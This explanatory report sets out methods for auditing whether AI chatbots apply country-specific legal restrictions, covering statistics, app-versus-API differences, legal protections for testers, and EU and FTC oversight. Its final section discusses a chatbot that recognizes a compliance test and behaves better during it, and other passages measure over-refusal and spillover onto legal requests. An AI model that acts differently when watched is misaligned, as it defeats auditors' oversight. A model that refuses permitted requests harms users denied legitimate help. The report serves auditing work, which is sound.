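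| Judge | Gemini app more restricted | Gemini API more restricted | ChatGPT app more restricted | ChatGPT API more restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The paper concludes that the apps are consistently more restrictive, but the human judgments barely support this. The researchers saw a difference in only 14 of 200 pairs, and the app was more restrictive in nine of those. If the apps and APIs were equally restrictive, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

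An AI judge may also have the restriction being tested. The researchers wanted to use Gemini as a judge too, but it blocked every attempt, citing safety. In a larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), Gemini and ChatGPT found evasive or incomplete answers about 16% of the time, while a classifier trained for the task found them 54% of the time. The researchers suggest the AI judges missed many cases because they too are biased toward safe, neutral answers.

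Part of that gap comes from the definition of moderation. The classifier counted a response as moderation when the model told a user that it strongly disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people. An auditor of the imaginary law shouldn't count that response, because the chatbot withheld nothing the user had asked for.

An auditor can still use an AI judge after checking its labels against human labels for each country and each kind of prompt. If the judge misses the same share of deflections in both countries, the rule's effect will usually look smaller than it is. If it misses a larger share in one country, the countries can appear to differ when they don't.

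### Calculating the effect

Suppose the auditor counts an answer as a refusal if the chatbot withholds the requested text, whether openly or by deflection. The results below are invented.

| Prompts | Refused in the imaginary country | Refused in the neighboring country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 92% | 15% | 77 points |
| Controls | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

The effect of the rule is the difference between the two differences:

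(92 − 15) − (4 − 3) = 76 percentage points

Subtracting the controls removes any difference that comes from the chatbot being stricter in the imaginary country for every kind of request. That difference is only one point here, but the subtraction would matter if the company applied a cautious general filter there.

The same calculation measures how much the rule increases refusals of legal requests. If the chatbot refused 21% of near misses inside the country and 6% outside it, the rule would have raised their refusal rate by (21 − 6) − (4 − 3) = 14 percentage points.

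The 76-point effect shows that the chatbot treats the two countries differently, but not that it obeys the law. It still wrote the forbidden material in 8% of cases inside the country, and that figure matters most to the country's regulator. A chatbot that refused every restricted prompt everywhere would never fail to apply the rule, but the effect would be zero. The auditor should therefore report the refusal rates as well as the effect.

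The 15% refusal rate in the neighboring country could be spillover from the law or general caution about the subject. If the auditor had results from before the law took effect, a rise from 3% to 15% would suggest spillover, while a steady 15% would suggest caution.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the auditor sends 300 restricted prompts from inside the country and the chatbot withholds the material every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

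p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 trials, *p* is 0.99%, so the auditor can say that the chatbot fails at most about 1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

It takes more trials to compare two low rates. Suppose the chatbot really refuses 5% of near misses inside the country and 2% outside it. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of trials needed in each country is approximately

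n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With 0.05 and 0.02, this gives about 585 trials, and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so the auditor should plan for about 590 per country. A gap as large as 92% versus 15% would usually show up with about ten. Small tests, like those reporters ran on Grok, can therefore reveal that a restriction is mostly missing but not that it works 98% of the time.

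### Why don't repeats count as new trials?

An auditor might reach 300 trials by sending 60 prompts five times each, but the fifth attempt adds little because a chatbot that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. In the apps that Wang and colleagues tested, two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, partly because the models were usually right.

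Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per prompt and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical ones. If *ρ* is 0.8, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 4%. When there are no failures, the auditor can't estimate *ρ* from the data, so a cautious auditor would count only the 60 prompts, which gives a bound of about 5%.

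Repeating a prompt helps find failures that happen only occasionally. But for the same total number of trials, more prompts with fewer repeats usually give a better estimate of how the chatbot treats the whole range of requests. The prompts should also differ in substance, since 300 versions of the Pride speech request would test little more than one version.

The correction can be large. Wang and Suresh found that, without a system prompt, the American models in their audit assumed Chinese rules 42.5 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese. Treating all the answers as independent would give a 95% interval of about 36 to 49 points. They instead redrew whole models and whole prompts at random 5,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which gave an interval of 17 to 65 points.

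### What happens when an auditor tests many rules?

Each test with a 5% false-alarm rate is another chance to accuse a company wrongly. If an auditor compares two countries on 50 rules and there is no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

Auditors can correct for this in two common ways. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is looser and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Both use the *p*-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

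Suppose the four lowest *p*-values among the 50 rules are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0027 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would flag four rules. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three, because it compares the lowest value with 0.001, the next with 0.002, the next with 0.003, and so on. Holm flags only one, because the second-lowest value is above its second threshold of 0.05/49, or about 0.00102.

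Wang and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to their 63 comparisons between apps and APIs. This correction suits a search for problems that deserve a closer look. Before publicly accusing a company of breaking a law, an auditor should retest the flagged rules with new prompts.

### Why test the app and not the API?

Researchers often test models through APIs because it is faster and cheaper, but a model can behave differently in the app. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API on a test of whether a model takes the user's side regardless of the facts.

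The researchers tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts that people had extracted from the apps. The average gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the models' randomness and reasoning settings didn't reliably close the gap either. The companies don't reveal exactly which model version each app uses, so some of the gap may come from different models.

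The gap between app and API results can go either way, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that apps are always worse. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more flattery in the app than through the API for three of four models. But on one measure, moral sycophancy, DeepSeek's rate was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app.

The difference could be even greater for a local rule, which none of these studies tested. An API request may lack the account data that the app has, and it usually comes from the developer's server, so its IP address doesn't show where the user is.

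In a 12-country study, Lipphardt and colleagues sent sensitive prompts to the APIs of eight models through VPNs and confirmed each location with a commercial database. The results show how companies respond to API requests from those countries, but the companies may treat people who use their apps there differently.

Another weakness of the comparison between countries is that not every model was available in every country. Russia had the highest rate of restricted answers, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight models were available there. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, restricted its answers more than any other model in the study. This mix of models could explain Russia's high rate even if no model treated Russians differently.

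Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted over half of its answers about German politics when the request came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. No obvious Indian law explains that. The researchers used ten fixed statements per topic and added up to ten more chosen at random, so the statements sent from India and Brazil may not have matched. They also sent each prompt only once. An audit that sent the same prompts from each country several times could show whether the difference is real.

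Some auditors won't be able to test the app at scale. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests building a copy of the chatbot from the same model and system prompt, then checking it against a small manual test of the real one. A copy could show how the model responds to the text of a local rule, but not whether the real app detects that a user is in the imaginary country.

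### What if the model changes during the audit?

Companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while keeping the same name, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. An unannounced update may have affected Common Sense Media's before-and-after tests of ChatGPT's teen mode.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a way to detect changes in a model behind an API that uses few tokens. They look for short inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change in the model can shift the odds toward one of them.

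To find these inputs, the researchers set the model's randomness as low as possible and send it each candidate three times. They keep the candidates that produce more than one answer and sample each 50 times as a reference. Later, they send up to five of these inputs three times each and check whether the mix of answers has changed.

They monitored 53 API services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public log confirmed that one of these, Together AI, had replaced one Mistral model with another. The other seven changes may also have been real, but nobody has confirmed them. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. However, the method works best when the tester can reduce the randomness in the model's answers, which chat apps generally don't allow.

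An auditor could send an app the same 50 harmless prompts every day and compare the answers. *You've Changed* (2025) found that simple features, such as the number of words and the share of long words, can distinguish one model from another. The researchers had not yet tested the method on chat models, so an auditor would first need to measure how much the app's answers vary on an ordinary day.

Sending the prompts from both countries at the same time also keeps some updates from skewing the comparison. If an update reaches both countries at once and makes the chatbot 5 points stricter on every prompt, the change cancels out of the difference of differences. An update that reaches one country a week earlier would still skew the result, so the auditor should plot the results by day and look for jumps.

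Repeated audits can also reveal new restrictions. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began to refuse some passages on medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill that would allow lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills. The researchers treat this as a lead. To connect it with the bill, they would have had to compare GPT-5's responses to users in Texas with its responses to users elsewhere.

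A company might also recognize an audit and behave better during it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a provider has substituted a different model. It avoids conspicuous patterns of queries so that the provider is less likely to recognize the test. The method requires a genuine copy of the model for comparison, so an auditor can't use it on a chatbot whose weights are secret. The auditor can still make an audit harder to detect by using ordinary-looking accounts, varying the wording and spreading the prompts over several weeks.

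The auditor should save every reply exactly as the app delivered it, with the time and the account. If the company later says it can't reproduce a failure, as xAI's companies did with Grok, both sides can examine the record.

### Are such tests legal?

Test accounts often violate a company's terms of service, which may ban automation or false information. In the United States, violating those terms is probably not a crime in itself. Researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination using false profiles brought the case *Sandvig v. Barr*. In a 2020 decision quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the judge concluded that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

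The Supreme Court also read that law narrowly in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. In its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, the ACLU, a civil rights group that campaigned for this outcome, reads the decision to mean that violating a website's terms is not enough for liability under the act. In a footnote, the court left open whether written policies can ever determine what counts as unauthorized access.

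DisputeSoft, a firm that advises on software litigation, notes in discussing the *Sandvig* decision that a company can still sue for breach of its terms. The company can also close an auditor's accounts, which would end the audit without a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify.

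Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered outside testers comprehensive protection. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported in January that HackerOne, a security company, has since published a standard promise to protect testers that companies can adopt. The promise covers only tests of companies that have adopted it, and a company that expects to fail an audit has little reason to do so.

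Testers can face more danger from the law under test than from the terms of service. Someone inside the imaginary country who asks for 300 Pride speeches might be accused of promoting same-sex relationships. The auditor could protect local testers by working from abroad through proxies, but would then have weaker evidence of how the chatbot treats people who live under the law. An auditor testing image rules in the United Kingdom, where even the request can be an offense, would need people who agree to appear in the test images.

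## What can an auditor with inside access or legal powers establish?

An outside auditor can show that a chatbot wrote a Pride speech for someone in the imaginary country, but usually can't show why. The system may have located the user in the wrong country, or the company may have forgotten to write a rule about speeches. An auditor who can read the company's records can tell which of these happened, and can check how the system treated real users as well as test accounts.

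### What do the company's records add?

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule table | Which rule the company meant to apply, and to whom | Whether the company read the law correctly |
| System prompts by region | The instructions the model received | Whether the model followed them |
| Classifier thresholds | How high a score must be before the classifier blocks an answer | Whether the company struck the right balance between errors |
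| Session logs | The place, age group and rule that the system selected | The user's true place and age |
| Change records | Which version of each rule and prompt was live at a given time | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Complaints | Refusals that annoyed someone | Failures that nobody minded |

Complaints are more likely to reveal sales that were wrongly refused than sales that were wrongly allowed. A customer in Munich who is wrongly refused wine may write to the company, but a 19-year-old in Ohio who is wrongly sold a bottle won't.

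A restriction in the model's weights does not appear in the rule table or the prompts. If a model refuses to help with a petition because of its training, the log contains an ordinary reply and no rule, so the auditor has to read the replies too.

### How does an auditor trace a session back to its rule?

Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the chatbot missed the rule on promotion in March. One check joins most of these records.

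1. The auditor draws sessions at random from the log of all sessions, including those in which no rule fired.
2. For each session, the auditor works out where the user was from evidence the system didn't use, such as the device's location, and sets aside the sessions where the evidence conflicts.
3. The change records show which version of the rule was live at that moment.
4. A local lawyer reads the request, the place and the user's age, but not the reply, and decides what the rule allowed.
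5. The auditor compares that decision with the reply and with the place, rule, prompt version and classifier score in the log.

The lawyer works out the set of permitted behaviors, *B* in the notation for conditional rules, and the auditor checks whether the reply is in it. If it isn't, the auditor can usually tell from the records which part of the system failed.

| What the records show about a speech the chatbot should have withheld | What failed |
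|---|---|
| The system placed the user in the neighboring country | The location signal |
| The rule table covers articles and posters but not speeches | The written rule |
| The region's system prompt was two versions out of date | The update |
| The classifier scored the speech 0.62 and blocks only above 0.70 | The threshold |
| The prompt contained the right rule and the model wrote the speech anyway | The model |

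To the user, all five failures look the same.

The first step matters because a log of fired rules omits the sessions where a rule should have fired but didn't. Suppose users inside the country had a million sessions in March and the rule fired in 2,000 of them. The auditor reads 400 of those 2,000 and finds that the rule should have fired in 360, which suggests about 1,800 correct applications in total. A company that checked only this log could report that its rule was right 90% of the time.

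The auditor also reads 4,000 of the other 998,000 sessions and finds four in which the rule should have been applied. That is only 0.1% of the sample, but across all 998,000 sessions it implies about 998 missed applications, or 36% of all the cases the rule covered (998 / 2,798).

This estimate is rough because it rests on only four failures, and the true share of missed applications could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 59%. The auditor can narrow the range by searching the sessions for mentions of same-sex relationships and reading many more of those, plus a lighter random sample of the rest in case the search misses some.

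Inside access also lets an auditor compare countries more cleanly than matched accounts do, by rerunning a logged request in the company's test environment and changing only the country. But the test environment may not match the live product, so the auditor should first rerun some sessions unchanged. If the chatbot refuses much more often than it did for the original users, the test environment doesn't match the live product well.

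The sessions are private conversations, and in the imaginary country some of them could be used as evidence against the users. The company should remove names and account numbers first, and the auditor should keep the data outside the country.

### Which parts of ChatGPT does EU law cover?

A company can usually refuse to show outsiders these records unless a law requires it to. The strongest current legal route to them is the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU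 risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports.

OpenAI has four months to prepare. From about the start of January 2027, it must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, undergo an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million are users of its search function, and many conversations never involve a search. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and gives the Commission power to investigate "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that ordinary chat is such a system, since OpenAI must also assess risks from related systems.

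A user can't easily tell whether a conversation falls within the designation. According to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026), ChatGPT itself determines when a question needs the live web. A request to find a wine shop in Munich would probably trigger a search and clearly fall within the designation. A request for a rally speech might not, and the auditor could then examine it only if chat counts as a related system. The Commission should decide whether it does before the first audit, because most of the local speech rules that matter apply to text the model writes without searching.

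The audit will check whether ChatGPT meets the duties in the Digital Services Act, not directly whether it obeys each country's laws. National law matters indirectly because OpenAI has to assess the risk that its service spreads illegal content, including content illegal in a single member state. The text of the Act on legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* requires these risk assessments to consider regional and linguistic aspects, "including when specific to a Member State".

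An auditor could therefore ask whether OpenAI identified France's law on Holocaust denial as relevant and whether its measures work in French. The auditor would have no reason to ask about Thailand's law on insulting the king.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

OpenAI does both. The Act limits the resulting conflict of interest. According to the text on Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and an auditor can't serve the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also can't sell the company certain other services for a year after the audit.

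The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a company to give the auditor all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to its systems, test environments, staff and premises. The company must also describe its internal controls and supply all past and present measurements of how well they work. The auditor chooses the sample without interference and must justify its size. The regulation counts an error or omission in the test environment as a misstatement, as it does a false figure in a report. These powers would be enough for every step of the check on logged sessions.

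But the auditor doesn't always have to carry out that check. Under the regulation, the auditor must always test a company's internal controls, but must test whether the company actually meets a duty only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.

The first audit will cover a period that starts four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. OpenAI then has three months to publish the report, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The public may therefore have to wait until about April 2028 to read it.

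### What have earlier audits achieved?

Large platforms have published two rounds of audits, in 2024 and 2025. KPMG, one of the auditors, compares the auditors' conclusions on individual duties in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

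Auditors still gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion in 2025, but a single negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

Some of the gains concern duties that resemble OpenAI's promise to tell users when it omits something for legal reasons. Platforms that remove a user's post have to explain why, and negative conclusions on this duty fell from 26% to 5%. The duty applies to services that host content, so it may not cover ChatGPT, but the drop suggests that yearly audits can push companies to give proper notices. Results worsened on other duties. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what a platform decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision.

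The totals don't prove that platforms improved. The second round included four new services, and auditors may have become more lenient or companies may have become better at documentation.

Inside access revealed things that no outside test could. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X told its first auditor, FTI Consulting, that it had assessed the risks of how it used data, but it never produced the assessment. TikTok's auditors reported that they couldn't confirm that users' choices had worked throughout the year, because they couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes to its recommendation system. An auditor of ChatGPT would face the same problem if OpenAI kept poor records of changes to its prompts and classifiers.

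### What do critics of the audits say?

One criticism is that a company can replace an auditor it dislikes. In the first round, FTI gave X negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced risks, and no other service received negative conclusions on those duties. X declined to follow the recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. Its stated reasons were that the Commission was already investigating it, that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

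X is unusual, since Albert found that only two of the 19 services with two rounds of reports changed auditors. But the rarity of changes doesn't show that the other auditors were independent. A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid conclusions that would lose it the client, and the rules on fees don't remove that reason. Having a public body choose the auditor and charge the company would remove it.

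BDO also withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, as an industry group of auditors recommends. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. That justifies caution about conclusions, but an auditor could still publish the tests and their results. If the Commission investigates ChatGPT's handling of illegal content, the public could lose the audit of that duty.

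For local rules, the most serious criticism of audits is that auditors examine documents more than behavior. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studies the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Meta's auditors passed the company after taking "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had stated. YouTube's auditors also passed it. They wrote that they had validated how it separates minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate.

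In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT, accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version after the user claimed to be 13. ChatGPT would have passed by Meta's standard, but an auditor who traced logged sessions would have found the failure.

Auditors can reply that Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and that the confidential parts may describe more testing. They can also reply that financial auditors check a bank's procedures without reviewing every transaction. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) applies this comparison to platforms. The comparison works for a rule in ordinary code, such as a table of drinking ages, because the code gives the same result each time, but it works badly for a model, which can receive the right instruction and still write the speech. Auditors of chatbots should therefore have to test behavior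 even when the documents look sound.

### Can researchers look inside?

Approved researchers can request internal data to study risks in the EU and how well a company reduces them. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that other researchers, including some at nonprofits, have a right to data publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface.

A researcher could use this route to request refusal rates by country and language, which would show whether a rule for France affects French speakers in Belgium. Progress may be slow. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for platform data by the end of 2025, and that researchers withdrew six of them. The procedure had opened only that October, so these figures are weak evidence of how it works now.

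### How does the FTC's inquiry differ?

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on October 14, 2026, as part of a probe into possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026) first reported this for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies in demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency reportedly also plans to make top AI executives testify about their products.

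These documents would let the FTC compare what a company told customers with what it knew. The agency's main consumer protection power covers unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to show that the company broke a law on alcohol or speech.

This could apply to local rules through OpenAI's promise of notice. Suppose the FTC found in OpenAI's logs that ChatGPT often left out content for legal reasons without telling American users. The FTC could argue that the promise was misleading even if every omission was lawful. OpenAI could answer that its Model Spec is partly a target, and that the company openly concedes in the Spec that its models don't fully follow it. The FTC would then have to show what ordinary users understood, since few of them read the Spec.

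This approach perversely makes a company that promises nothing about local rules harder to accuse of deception than one that promises a notice. The FTC can partly address this through its power over unfair practices, which doesn't depend on a promise. But it must show substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. An injury to a minor might meet that test, but the omission of a paragraph about a king rarely would. Several states have sued OpenAI over harm to children.

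| | EU audit | EU researcher access | FTC demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI, every year | A researcher, through a national regulator | The FTC |
| What it tests | The duties in the Digital Services Act | Risks in the EU | Unfair or deceptive practices |
| What the public gets | A report without its confidential parts | Published research | Usually nothing, unless the FTC brings or settles a case |

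The reported focus of the FTC's inquiry is safety incidents, and the agency has announced no findings about either company's local rules.

### What if the model recognizes the test?

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested than it does with users. No figure is known for how often models recognize a compliance test.

The model could rarely suspect a test, because a request for a speech looks like something an ordinary user would type. It could suspect one often if an auditor sends hundreds of neatly varied requests about one law. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

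If it does change its answer, the effect could be large. Let *w* be the share of test prompts the model recognizes, *f* its failure rate with ordinary users and *g* its failure rate when it recognizes a test. The auditor measures

measured failure rate = w × g + (1 − w) × f

Suppose the chatbot fails to apply a rule to 10% of the users it covers, but never fails when it detects a test. The auditor would measure a failure rate of 5% if the chatbot detects half the test prompts, and 0.5% if it detects 95% of them. At the 0.5% rate, a test with 300 prompts has a 22% chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, the auditor would conclude that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

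The auditor could also overestimate spillover. A model that detects signs of a test might become too cautious and refuse to write a history of Pride rallies that it would write for a real newspaper.

An auditor can check whether recognizing a test changes a chatbot's behavior without knowing how often the chatbot recognizes one. The auditor could add an obvious hint, such as a line stating that the request is part of a compliance review, to a randomly chosen half of the prompts. If the chatbot applies the rule equally often with and without the hint, recognition probably has little effect on the results. If the hint makes a clear difference, any prompt the chatbot recognizes as a test could give a misleading result.

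With inside access, the auditor can also compare replies to test prompts with those real users got to similar requests. If the chatbot withheld 99% of the speeches in the test but only 90% in the logs, the test result was probably too high. The logs are better evidence because those users were not part of a test and the chatbot answered them before the auditor chose the sample.
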